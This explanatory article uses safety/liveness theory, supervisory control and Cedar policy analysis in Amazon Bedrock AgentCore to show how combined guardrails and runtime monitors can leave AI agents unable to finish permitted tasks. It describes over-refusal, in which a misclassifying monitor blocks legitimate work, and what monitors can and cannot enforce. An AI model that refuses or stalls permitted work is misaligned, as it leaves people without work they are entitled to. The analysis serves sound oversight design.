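# How stacked guardrails can leave AI agents unable to complete legitimate tasks

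## Safety, liveness and what it means for a task to be blocked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a record, and software carries them out. Developers and their customers add guardrails, which are rules or mechanisms that can refuse or stop an action. A guardrail can fail by letting a harmful action through, and a set of guardrails can also fail by leaving the agent no permitted way to finish a task that everybody involved wants done. Computer scientists and control engineers developed the theory of this second kind of failure for concurrent programs and factory machinery, decades before language models existed, and most of it applies to agents.

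Suppose a small firm asks its office agent to send the year's payroll file to an outside accountant. The agent's instructions allow payroll data to leave the firm only in encrypted form. The mail system blocks any outgoing attachment it cannot scan, including encrypted files. The agent does not have permission to upload files to outside websites. Each rule is reasonable, since encryption protects the staff, scanning catches leaks and malware, and the ban on uploads keeps company files off unknown servers. But the agent cannot send the file, because a plain attachment breaks the encryption rule, the mail system blocks an encrypted one, and the agent has no other channel.

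Refusals can come from several layers. The model itself tends to decline some requests because of its training. The system prompt, which the developer places ahead of the user's request, adds standing rules for the particular job. Outside the model, a permission policy limits which tools and data the agent may use, a runtime monitor inspects actions as the agent attempts them, and a person must approve some actions. An action goes through only if every layer allows it. If layer i allows a set Rᵢ of possible runs, the layers together allow only the intersection R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, which may contain no run that completes the task.

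### Bad things that never happen, good things that eventually do

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in a 1977 paper on proving multiprocess programs correct. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Lamport later defined safety precisely, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

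They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of runs. Here α stands for a finite sequence of states and β for an infinite one that continues it.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ lies in P.

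A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable moment and can't be repaired afterwards. Sending the payroll file unencrypted, for example, can't be undone. "The accountant eventually receives the file" is a liveness property. A log of failed attempts, however long, can't be used to prove it false, because the next attempt might succeed. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because "the accountant receives the file by Friday" becomes false when Friday ends without the file arriving.

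Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P. It consists of the runs that never reach a point at which P has become impossible. Let L contain every run except those that are in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of P̄ and L is P, so it remains to show that L is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning α would have no continuation in L, so every run starting with α would be in P̄ but not in P. Removing those runs from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

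In the payroll task, the safety requirement is that no unencrypted copy leaves the firm, and the liveness requirement is that a copy eventually arrives. With agents, different people tend to write these two requirements, because the prohibitions come from guardrails and the goal comes from the user's request.

Intersecting safety properties always gives another safety property, but intersecting liveness properties may not give a liveness property. In an example from Alpern and Schneider, one property requires a run to end by repeating state a for ever, and the other requires it to end by repeating state b for ever. Any finite beginning can be continued to satisfy either property, so both are liveness properties, but no run satisfies both.

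### Why an idle agent keeps the rules

If no run in a set does the bad thing, no run in a subset does either, so ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. Schneider concluded in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that several security mechanisms working in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so engineers can write one complicated policy as many simple ones. Schneider also noted that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy enforces every looser one that the stricter policy implies. He warned that this has "potentially significant adverse consequences", because the stricter policy may forbid acceptable runs and, in the limiting case, forbids every run.

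Adding a guardrail therefore cannot make the agent less safe by the existing guardrails' measure, so each addition seems to have no downside. An agent that takes no actions gets a perfect score, because it sends no unencrypted files, uploads nothing and never triggers the scanner. A count of violations therefore cannot distinguish a careful agent from one that cannot act. This holds for rules that forbid actions, as most guardrails do, but an idle agent would still break a rule that sets a deadline.

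### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider showed that adding another monitor cannot enforce the liveness half if the monitor works by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to break the policy. This class includes firewalls, operating-system kernels and most other enforcement mechanisms in the literature at the time.

Such a monitor observes only one run, so its policy must be a test that each run passes or fails individually. Because the monitor cannot predict later steps, it must reject an unacceptable beginning even if a later step would fix it, since the program might stop before taking that step. Any rejection must also come after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the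 service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller may simply stop.

Guardrails on agents often refuse one action and return an error, whereas Schneider's monitors end the whole run. He considered this variation and found that letting monitors notify the program instead of halting it makes no additional policies enforceable. Some safety properties are also unenforceable. "Nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource" is violated at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, accounts for this by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe.

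*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a monitor more powerful than one that can only stop the program. It can also suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. For example, a guardrail of this kind could encrypt an outgoing payroll file itself, where an ordinary one would refuse to send the file unencrypted. These powers let the monitor hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them once the series is acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction. The monitor can therefore enforce every safety property that a stop-only monitor can, and some liveness properties too.

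Their example is the policy that a run which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the audit arrives. If it never arrives, the run has no visible effect, and the proof assumes that such an empty run is valid. The gain is real but limited, because the monitor keeps unaudited work invisible but an agent that achieves nothing still complies. Even these monitors cannot enforce termination or, once there are two resources, the policy that every opened resource is eventually closed. Ligatti and colleagues add a practical limit. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide that the email should not be sent. If an agent works mostly by calling outside services, this limit prevents the monitor from withholding many of its actions.

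### Supervisors that must leave a way to finish

None of this covers whether a program surrounded by monitors can still complete its work. Control engineers considered that question from early on, because a production line that never damages a part is still useless if it never finishes one. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded the theory of supervisory control with *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) and surveyed it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989).

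An automaton models the system as a set of states and events that move it from one state to another. A supervisor observes the events so far and decides which events to disable next. It can disable only controllable events. It cannot prevent uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet, and it cannot force any event to happen. Certain states are marked to show that a task is complete, and the system is nonblocking if every sequence of events it can generate can be extended to one that ends in a marked state.

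For an agent, tool calls are controllable actions, while tool results and outages are uncontrollable events. The marked states correspond to terminal states, the states that count as a proper end of a run. Whoever builds the model decides whether these include stopping or handing over to a human, and that decision can change whether a task counts as blocked. In the payroll case, the task is blocked if only delivery counts as a proper end, but not if telling the user it can't be done also counts.

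Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms joined by one-way doors, each reserved for one of the animals. The supervisor can lock every door but one. The animals must never share a room, it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms, and within those limits they should have as much freedom as possible. The method first removes the joint positions in which the animals share a room or from which they can't both return. It then restricts the remaining behaviour until the unlockable door can never lead outside what is allowed. The resulting supervisor locks the mouse in when the cat leaves its room. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor keeps the cat locked in and lets the mouse enter only the rooms from which it can return.

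Ordinary guardrails don't remove dead ends, states from which an agent can no longer complete its task. If a dead end is harmless in itself, a rule that checks only for harm will allow the move that leads to it.

A blocked agent is in either deadlock, where no action is permitted, or livelock, where actions are permitted but none leads to a terminal state. The payroll agent is in livelock if only delivery counts as finishing, because it can still open, encrypt and decrypt the file, draft a covering note, and resend the file, which the mail system will reject again. Livelock is probably more common, since most agents can nearly always write another message or reread another document. It is also harder to notice from outside because the agent looks busy.

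### Three claims about finishing

"The agent can finish the task" may mean several things. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, distinguishes them. In this notation, A means "on every run", E means "on some run", G means "at every point" and F means "at some point".

- EF goal: from the start, some permitted run reaches the goal.
- AG EF goal: from every state that the agent can reach under the rules, some permitted run reaches the goal.
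- AF goal: every permitted run reaches the goal.

Suppose the accountant offers a secure upload page with a single-use link, and the firm permits uploads there. EF goal now holds, since the agent can prepare the file, open the link and upload. AG EF goal still fails, because an agent that opens the link too early to test it uses it up and is stuck at the mail scanner again. A test that covers only the sensible route will pass without revealing this dead end. If the agent may ask for a fresh link at any time and the accountant can always supply one, AG EF goal holds as well. AF goal still fails, because the agent might keep asking for links forever, or the page might be down on every visit.

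If terminal states replace the goal, AG EF is the nonblocking condition. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) makes the same distinction in control engineering terms. Nonblocking means that the system can reach a marked state, while liveness means that it will do so infinitely often.

AG EF goal is the more natural requirement for guardrails. AF goal depends on the agent choosing to finish and on outside conditions allowing it, and rules that can only refuse actions can guarantee it only by blocking every path on which the agent never finishes. If any supervisor achieves AG EF goal, there is a single most permissive one that does, so "restrict the agent no more than necessary" has a definite answer. AF goal has no such optimum in general. Suppose an agent can always either retry or finish. A limit of three retries guarantees that it finishes, and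 a limit of four does too while allowing more. Any limit can be raised in this way, but removing it destroys the guarantee.

AG EF goal is a weak condition because it requires only that some permitted run lead to the goal from each reachable state. That run may depend on uncontrollable events, such as a server recovering or a manager replying, and the formula counts it however unlikely those events are. A rule set can therefore be formally nonblocking even if the agent would rarely finish its task in practice.

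AG EF goal is not a property of runs in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and this matters for testing. The agent that may either retry or finish at each step satisfies AG EF goal, because it can finish from every state. If finishing is forbidden, AG EF goal fails and the agent can only retry forever. That was already one of its possible runs, so if every run passed a test before the change, every run still passes it. The change removed an alternative, and no single run shows which alternatives were available. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020) note in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* that the corresponding requirement in supervisory control "is not a linear property". By the opening step of Schneider's argument, a stop-only monitor therefore cannot enforce AG EF goal exactly. Checking it requires examining the rules together with a model of the system.

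Checking whether a single deterministic automaton is nonblocking takes time proportional to its size, as Masopust (2017) notes in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*. A stack of guardrails, each with its own memory of what has happened, is a collection of automata running together. For such collections, Masopust considers an efficient general method unlikely, though he cites work in which model checkers handled several practical systems of 100 million states.

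### Machine closure

Computer scientists who specify programs call much the same condition machine closure. A pair made of a safety property S and a liveness property L is machine closed if every finite history that S permits can continue into a complete run that satisfies both S and L. Liveness alone requires only that every finite history have some conceivable continuation that satisfies L, whether or not S permits it. "The accountant eventually receives the file" is therefore a liveness property even in the firm whose rules make delivery impossible. Let S describe what the tools can do and what the guardrails allow, and let L be "the task eventually gets done". Machine closure then fails exactly when the agent can obey every rule and still reach a point from which no permitted continuation completes the task. If a finished task stays finished, machine closure agrees with AG EF goal.

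*Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a post on the mailing list for Lamport's specification language TLA+, asks whether Alpern and Schneider's decomposition always gives a machine-closed pair. The construction described above does, because P̄ admits a finite history only if that history can still grow into a run in P. If the prohibitions were derived from the set of acceptable completed runs, then, blocked tasks could not arise. But security staff and developers write guardrails for whole classes of tasks, usually without the particular task in view, and others add more later. Even rules that are each nonblocking may conflict and block a task when combined.

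### Bad rules and bad verdicts

So far, each guardrail has applied its own rule correctly. But many guardrails rely on a classifier, a model that estimates whether an action is harmful, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose the firm exempts encrypted mail to its accountant from scanning, but a separate monitor misclassifies a payroll file as stolen data and stops the message. The written rules now allow the task, but the monitor's error blocks it. This is over-refusal. Finding out how often it happens requires measurement, whereas the original block followed from the rules alone.

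To tell the cases apart, we can ask whether the agent could complete the task if every guardrail applied its rule perfectly. If it could, misjudgement was the obstacle, and a better classifier will help, though sometimes a clearer description of the action is enough. If it could not, the rules themselves block the task. In the firm as first described, both rules were applied correctly, since the scanner could not read the attachment and the agent was not allowed to send the file unencrypted. Someone with the authority to change a rule would have had to do so. The agent may not know which situation it is in, since the error message can be the same in both.

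## Two approval rules that work alone and fail together

Two small constructed examples show how rules that are each nonblocking can block a task together. In both, every guardrail applies its rule correctly.

### A report that the agent can never send

An agent has written a report for readers outside the company. A manager approved the outline before the agent wrote the text, and will grant any later request for approval. Two rules govern sending the report.

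- Rule A: the agent may send the report only if nobody has edited it since the last approval.
- Rule B: the agent may send the report only if somebody has redacted it since the last approval.

Redacting, which means removing names and other personal details, counts as an edit. Rule A ensures that the text leaving the company is the text the manager read. Rule B might come from a privacy officer who thinks the manager needs the names to judge the report but outsiders must not see them.

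Each rule depends only on whether one kind of change has happened since the last approval, so an automaton with two states can represent it. Approval moves Rule A's automaton to the state *fresh*, and any edit moves it to *stale*. It permits sending only when fresh. Approval moves Rule B's automaton to the state *raw*, redaction moves it to *redacted*, and other edits leave its state unchanged. It permits sending only when redacted. The report starts out stale and raw, because the agent has written text since the outline's approval but has redacted nothing.

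The agent can get approval and then send under rule A alone, and it can redact and then send under rule B alone. Each sequence works from either state of that rule's automaton, so each rule is nonblocking, and an engineer who tests the rules one at a time will find nothing wrong.

With both rules in force, the joint automaton has a state for each pair, which makes four.

| Joint state | After approval | After redaction | After another edit | May the agent send? |
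|---|---|---|---|---|
| stale, raw (start) | fresh, raw | stale, redacted | stale, raw | No, both rules forbid it |
| fresh, raw | fresh, raw | stale, redacted | stale, raw | No, rule B forbids it |
| stale, redacted | fresh, raw | stale, redacted | stale, redacted | No, rule A forbids it |
| fresh, redacted | fresh, raw | stale, redacted | stale, redacted | Yes, but no action leads here |

The agent can reach three of the four states but is not allowed to send the report in any of them. Approving the report makes it fresh but raw, and redacting it makes it stale. The wording of the rules leads to the same conclusion, since rule A forbids any edit after the last approval and rule B requires one.

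This is a livelock, because the agent can alternate between approval and redaction forever without ever sending the report, even though each of those steps succeeds. The error messages may even prolong the loop. If the agent tries to send the approved report, it gets an error that the report must be redacted first. If it redacts the report and tries again, it gets an error that the text has changed and needs approval. Each message is correct about how to satisfy one rule, but following it breaks the other. Every round also requires another approval from the manager.

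### An approval spent too early

In the second example, an agent has to put a new version of some software on the production servers, which customers use. It can also deploy to staging, a copy of the production system used for testing. The company has two rules.

- Every deployment, to staging or to production, spends one approval.
- The company issues only one approval per change window, the period it sets aside for changes.

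The agent has to finish within the current window. Each rule is nonblocking on its own. If only the first rule applies, an agent that has deployed to staging can get a second approval and continue. The second rule alone makes approvals scarce, but no deployment needs one.

Together, the two rules allow only two complete runs. Both start with the agent getting approval, since it can't deploy without it. If it then deploys to production, it has finished. If it deploys to staging to test first, as a careful engineer would, it uses up its approval and can't get another. It then can't deploy anything more, so it is deadlocked as far as these three actions go.

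The report task is impossible because no order of steps completes it. In temporal logic, EF goal (the goal can be reached) is false. The deployment task contains an avoidable trap, because one order of steps works but another leaves the agent stuck. EF goal is therefore true, but AG EF goal (the goal can still be reached from every state the agent might get into) is false. An observer who sees only a stuck agent can't easily tell which problem it has, though starting again with a different plan would help only with the deployment task.

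The result also depends on how much time the model covers. If it includes the next change window, the stranded agent can wait for a new approval, so the two rules together are nonblocking. Whether that wait is acceptable depends on the task's deadline.

### The nonconflict condition

Control engineers ran into this problem because they like to build supervisors one requirement at a time. In *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham and Ramadge (1988) considered behaviour that must satisfy several restrictions at once, and worked out conditions under which engineers can handle each restriction separately. The central condition also appears in Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey.

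Let K₁ be the set of completed runs that the first rule permits, and K₂ the set that the second permits. A prefix of a run is any beginning of it, from the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, up to the whole run. Let pre(K) be the set of all prefixes of runs in K. The rules are nonconflicting if

pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

The right-hand side contains the partial runs that the agent could still complete under each rule alone, perhaps in a different way for each. The left-hand side contains those it could complete in a way that satisfies both rules. Everything on the left is also on the right, so the condition fails only if the right-hand side contains a partial run that the left-hand side lacks. Ramadge and Wonham showed that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together exactly when the sets of completed runs they allow are nonconflicting.

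For the report, a completed run ends with sending. No such run satisfies both rules, so K₁ ∩ K₂ is empty, and so is the left-hand side. The right-hand side contains at least the empty run, because at the start the agent could still finish under either rule alone. The condition therefore fails before the agent has done anything.

For the deployment, the only completed run that satisfies both rules is "approve, deploy to production". The left-hand side consists of that run, the single step "approve" and the empty run. The right-hand side also contains "approve, deploy to staging", which leads into the trap. From there the agent could get a second approval under the first rule alone, or deploy without one under the second alone.

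Whether two rules conflict depends on what counts as finishing. Ramadge and Wonham point out that two prefix-closed sets, meaning sets that contain every prefix of their members, never conflict. A list of prohibitions gives such a set if a run may stop anywhere and still count as properly ended. So someone who writes only prohibitions and never defines finishing can't detect a conflict between them. A joint check for blocked tasks has to count only the goal state as finishing, since both examples would pass if the agent could also finish by telling the user that the task can't be done.

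The condition extends to any number of rules, as Komenda and Masopust (2023) state in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*. Checking the rules in pairs is not enough. In the payroll example, any two of the firm's three rules would let the agent deliver the file, as a plain attachment, an encrypted attachment or an encrypted upload, depending on the pair, but all three together block the task.

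### What a coordinator can repair

In modular synthesis, engineers compute a separate supervisor for each requirement, check whether the supervisors conflict, and add a coordinator if they do. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (Liu, Cai and Cai, 2025) defines a coordinator as a higher-level supervisor "whose sole role is to remove blocking states".

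Writing a separate rule for each requirement is attractive because it is simpler. Ramadge and Wonham describe a small factory in which two machines put parts into a buffer that holds three, and a third machine takes them out. The buffer must not overflow, the third machine must not try to take a part from an empty buffer, and two more requirements set the order of repairs after breakdowns. A single supervisor that enforces all these requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions, too many for Ramadge and Wonham to draw. A few small supervisors, one per requirement, control the factory in exactly the same way and are far easier to design.

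Such a combination automatically preserves safety, but it may not preserve the ability to finish. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) considers systems whose parts form a tree, where engineers build a separate supervisor for each part. It notes that the combined supervisor always satisfies safety and never disables an uncontrollable event, but that engineers have to verify separately that it is nonblocking unless the requirements are prefix-closed.

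A coordinator can fix the deployment example by forbidding deployments to staging. The agent then gets its approval and deploys straight to production, and it can no longer get stuck. This is the least restrictive fix, because within one window every run that includes staging gets stuck.

The drawback of this repair is that the new version reaches customers untested. The coordinator preserves the written goal and rules, and no rule required testing. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent may deploy to production only after deploying to staging. The task now needs two deployments, but each window provides only one approval, so no sequence of actions can complete it. The company would have to change the rules, for example by exempting staging from the approval rule or issuing two approvals per window.

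Coordinators can be small even for complicated systems. Liu and colleagues tested their method on a standard benchmark in which five automated vehicles carry parts between stations in a factory. Nine requirements keep two vehicles from occupying the same zone, limit loading at the input stations and stop the workstations from overfilling or running empty. The nine separate supervisors conflict, but one coordinator with 10 states resolves this. Together, the supervisors and coordinator allow as much freedom as a single supervisor designed for the whole system.

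The method first groups the supervisors by which parts of the system their requirements share. It checks each group for conflicts, adds a coordinator if it finds any, replaces the group with a simplified model, and repeats the process on the simplified models until one group remains. The choice of groups affects the size of the coordinator, which had 64 states with two large groups and 10 with four smaller ones. Researchers working by hand had earlier found a coordinator with 7 states for the same system.

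Like any supervisor, a coordinator can only disable controllable actions. Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen (2016), in *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control*, warn that a careless design might forbid uncontrollable events, which may be physically impossible to prevent. Suppose a build server may automatically deploy any newly approved version to staging before the agent can act, and the coordinator can't control that server. The task is still possible because the agent sometimes gets to production first, but no coordinator can guarantee that the approval will be there when the agent needs it. The coordinator can keep the agent out of the trap only by withholding the approval, and then the agent can't deploy at all. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the largest controllable set of acceptable runs is empty.

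For the report, the set of acceptable runs is empty. A coordinator can only remove runs, so somebody has to change a rule. If rule A ignores redactions, the agent can get approval, redact and send, because redaction now leads from "fresh, raw" to the fourth joint state. Alternatively, rule B could require redaction before the last approval, so that the manager approves the redacted text. Under the first change, the report goes out without the manager having read its final form, and under the second, the manager has to judge it without the names. The choice depends on what the approval is for, which neither the agent nor a checking program can determine from the rules.

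### The cost of the joint check

Each added rule multiplies the number of joint states. Two rules with two states each give four joint states, which fit in a small table. Ten rules with four states each give up to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. Existing model checkers can handle that many, although modeling the task and its tools multiplies the total again. A hundred such rules give up to about 10⁶⁰ joint states, too many for any program to check one by one.

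Clever algorithms may avoid listing all the states, but complexity theory limits how much they can help. Masopust describes how the difficulty of checking whether nonblocking deterministic automata stay nonblocking together depends on their number and which events they share.

- If they share no events, they never block one another and no check is necessary.
- If their number is fixed in advance, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. The exponent grows with the number of automata, however, because k automata of n states each have up to nᵏ joint states.
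- If any number of automata share exactly one event, the problem is NP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly.
- If any number of automata share any events, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

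The case with no shared events is less useful for guardrails than it sounds, because the task itself counts as one of the automata. A ban on email and a ban on uploads share no events, and each leaves the other channel open. Together they block any delivery that must go by email or upload, because the delivery task shares an event with both bans.

Rules that run independently except for a common clock share only one event, the tick, but that is enough to make the problem hard. In Masopust's proof, each automaton counts ticks around a cycle and accepts only at certain counts. The cycle lengths are prime numbers or products of three primes. A moment when every automaton accepts corresponds to a solution of a logical formula, and finding solutions to such formulas is NP-complete.

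Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, proved similar results for several related questions, including whether a supervisor exists that makes a modular system behave exactly as specified. They conclude that memory-efficient methods may exist but time-efficient ones most likely do not. Letting a supervisor work out what to disable while the system runs helps when the system is modelled as a single automaton, but they found that it doesn't help modular systems in the same way. A runtime monitor that looked ahead for dead ends would face the same difficulty if it had to handle arbitrary collections of rules.

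These results describe the worst case, and a particular set of ten or twenty guardrails may be easy to check. But they suggest that an organisation with hundreds of interacting rules shouldn't rely on an exhaustive check, and would do better to keep its rules in a form that makes conflicts impossible or easy to find.

### Rules that are safe to combine

Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, identified one such form. They had noticed that, for several real installations, computing a supervisor added nothing to the requirements engineers had already written. Their conditions, given below without some technical detail, explain why.

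- The system consists of components that share no events.
- Each component can get from any of its states to any other, and has at least one marked state.
- Each requirement says that a certain controllable action needs a certain condition, and no other requirement restricts that action.
- The condition is a list of alternatives, and each alternative mentions any given component at most once.
- Every component that a condition mentions is a sensor, which the supervisor can observe but not control.

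If all of these hold, the requirements themselves act as a nonblocking supervisor, and no less restrictive one exists. No rule restricts the sensors, so every sensor can reach each of its states. Every condition can therefore come true at some point, and no rule disables an action permanently.

The last condition is often too strict, because rules may need to refer to things that other rules restrict. For example, one motor of a hydraulic arm should run only while the opposing motor is off. Goorden and colleagues therefore drop that condition and draw a graph instead, with an arrow from each component that has a restricted action to every component the restriction depends on. If no path of arrows leads back to the component where it started, the rules are still safe to combine. Components that depend on nothing else can reach all their states, so those that depend only on them can too, and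 so on up the graph.

If the arrows form a cycle, the rules may block, and engineers have to compute supervisors for the cycle and for everything that depends on it. They can't always treat two cycles separately. In one of the paper's examples, a component is in a state with two exits. A supervisor for one cycle permanently closes the first exit, and a supervisor for the other cycle permanently closes the second. Either supervisor alone would leave the component a way out, but together they trap it. The method therefore merges any groups that share a component.

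This was tested on two systems. The first was a small production line that the manufacturer Festo builds for training engineers. It had 75 component models and 214 requirements. Computing a single supervisor for the whole line took 370 seconds, and the supervisor added no restrictions. The graph reduced the work to five separate problems, the largest with 512 states, and each took less than a second.

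The second was the control system of the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel, a road tunnel south of Rotterdam. Its 1,668 requirements govern equipment such as ventilation, lighting and barriers, and the uncontrolled model has about 10²²⁶ states. The graph made it possible to leave out 68% of the component models and 21% of the requirements, after which computing a supervisor took 19.4 seconds. Without that reduction, one method still produced a set of separate supervisors in about 220 seconds, but the two programs used for checking whether those supervisors conflicted both ran out of memory.

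Other researchers have looked for conditions on the events that components share. Komenda and Masopust review one such condition, that all shared events are controllable, meaning that a supervisor can refuse them. With suitable requirements, separately built supervisors then allow everything a single central one would. But the result that extends this approach beyond prefix-closed requirements assumes that the supervisors don't conflict. The report example shows that controllability alone isn't enough, because approving, editing and sending are all controllable and the two rules still block the task.

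Komenda and Masopust study supervisors that can't observe every event, and guardrails usually can't either. A mail scanner, for instance, receives outgoing messages but not the earlier edits. Komenda and Masopust show that supervisors built separately can match a central one of the same type if all the shared events are observable, and they illustrate this with the patient table of an MRI scanner.

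Both constructed examples violate the conditions that Goorden and colleagues set, and the violations are easy to spot. If we treat the report as one component that can be approved, edited or redacted, rule A allows sending only when it is approved and rule B only when it is redacted, so two requirements restrict the same action. Merging them doesn't help, because the merged condition mentions the report twice and requires it to be in two states at once.

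The deployment example violates the condition that every component can return to its earlier states. Once the company has issued the window's only approval, it cannot issue another in that window. The condition also fails for anything else an agent can use up but not replace, such as a single-use link, a spending limit or a daily quota of calls to a service. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that involve such resources, even if each rule is simple, so these rules need to be checked together.

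## Amazon's permission policies for agents, and approvals that nobody is allowed to give

At least one commercial product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, already checks an agent's rules together before enforcing them, though only for single actions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, made the service generally available on March 3, 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

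The service puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway turns each tool call into a request that lists the user, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments. The model chooses the arguments but can't alter the user's identity, which comes from a login token. A policy engine checks the request against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. AWS says the agent can't bypass these rules because they run outside its code, but they cover only calls that go through the gateway.

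Every Cedar policy is either a permit or a forbid, with conditions on the request. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how they combine:

- If any forbid matches, the engine denies the request.
- If no forbid matches and at least one permit does, the engine allows it.
- If nothing matches, the engine denies it.

The engine allows a request when at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. A new permit can therefore enlarge the set of allowed requests, but it cannot restore a request that a forbid has blocked. Adding a forbid can only shrink the set.

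The table shows a shop adding four policies for its refund agent, one at a time. The permit and the 90-day limit resemble AWS's examples, and the other two are invented.

| Policy added | Refunds the agent may still make |
|---|---|
| Permit refunds under $500 | Any refund under $500 |
| Forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old | Under $500, on orders up to 90 days old |
| Forbid refunds on orders less than 30 days old | Under $500, on orders 30 to 90 days old |
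| Forbid refunds on orders 30 or more days old | None |

The payments team wants no refunds in the first 30 days because a customer's bank may still reverse the payment. The returns team has shortened the refund period to 30 days. Either rule alone would leave some refunds possible, but together they block them all, so somebody has to change or delete a forbid.

Sometimes policies are meant to deny every request of a certain kind. Sample code from AWS, for example, includes an emergency policy that forbids all refunds. When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that it can determine the policies would always deny. AWS presents this as a protection, since a model can't try to call a tool that isn't on its list. But during an emergency shutdown, the agent then has no refund tool and gets no error message about refunds, so it can't tell the customer which rule is responsible.

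### What Cedar's analysis can prove

Cedar has no loops, and its decisions depend only on the current request. Software can therefore translate each policy into a logical formula about the fields of a request, and a solver can search for a request that makes the formula true. For the four refund policies, the formula is

amount < 500 ∧ ¬(age > 90) ∧ ¬(age < 30) ∧ ¬(age ≥ 30),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". No request satisfies it, because every order is either less than 30 days old or not. This proves that the agent can't refund any order at all, which no number of test refunds could do.

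AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of what the analysis reports. One permit requires a customer to belong to both the Gold and the Platinum tier, so it can never apply. Another allows discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. The analysis also checks the whole policy set when a company attaches it to a gateway. For example, a permit allows Gold customers refunds under $100, but a forbid blocks refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The forbid cancels everything the permit allows, so attaching the set fails and the policy author gets a description of the conflict. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy set and report which actions have become easier or harder to get permission for.

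For a task that takes a single tool call, this is close to the joint check recommended in the previous sections. Companies can also describe their rules in plain English and have a language model write the Cedar policies, and the analysis catches some of the model's mistakes. AWS says this makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

AWS also writes that companies need "mathematical certainty" that their policies will behave as intended. The analysis can't provide that, because it has no separate record of what the company intended. AWS's own *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, gives the requirement as refunds of $500 or less, but its policy allows only amounts under $500, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500. These checks would miss this error, because the policy allows some requests and denies others, and there is no second policy for it to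 conflict with.

### Trying a policy on real traffic

A company can also run a policy in log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates it on real requests and logs the result without acting on it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends watching how many decisions the policy would have changed. If that count stays at zero, AWS says, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic.

The count can mislead when a company tests several policies at once, because the engine compares each log-only policy with the active ones but not with the other log-only ones. Suppose an active policy permits refunds under $100. One team tests a permit that would raise the limit to $500, and another tests a forbid on refunds of $100 or more. The engine already denies those larger refunds, so the forbid changes no decisions and its count stays at zero. The permit's log shows that it would allow more refunds.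 If the company activates both, the forbid overrides the permit and the limit stays at $100.

Logging the combined decision would reveal this. AgentCore can log it when the whole engine is in log-only mode, but then the gateway enforces no policies, and AWS advises against switching existing policies to log-only in production.

Log-only mode also lets the agent continue after an action that the policy would have blocked, so the log doesn't show whether the agent, if blocked, would have found another permitted way to finish or become stuck.

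### Three steps and two people

Many tasks need several requests from different people. Companies often divide the steps of a payment among employees so that nobody can commit fraud alone, a principle called separation of duty.

Suppose a company requires one person to prepare each payment, a second to approve it and a third to pay it. Only Ana and Ben have authority over payments, and each may perform any of the steps. If Ana prepares a payment and Ben approves it, neither can pay it because each has already performed a step. Swapping their roles doesn't help. Agents acting for Ana and Ben are stuck too, because their requests carry Ana's and Ben's identities.

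Cedar's analysis could miss this even if every request lists the people who performed the earlier steps. The payment rule would then forbid any payment whose payer also prepared or approved the invoice. A solver looking for a permitted payment would find one in which Ana pays an invoice that Ben both prepared and approved. That request can never arise, because another rule stops Ben from approving his own invoice. But the solver's formula covers only the payment request, not the rules for the earlier steps.

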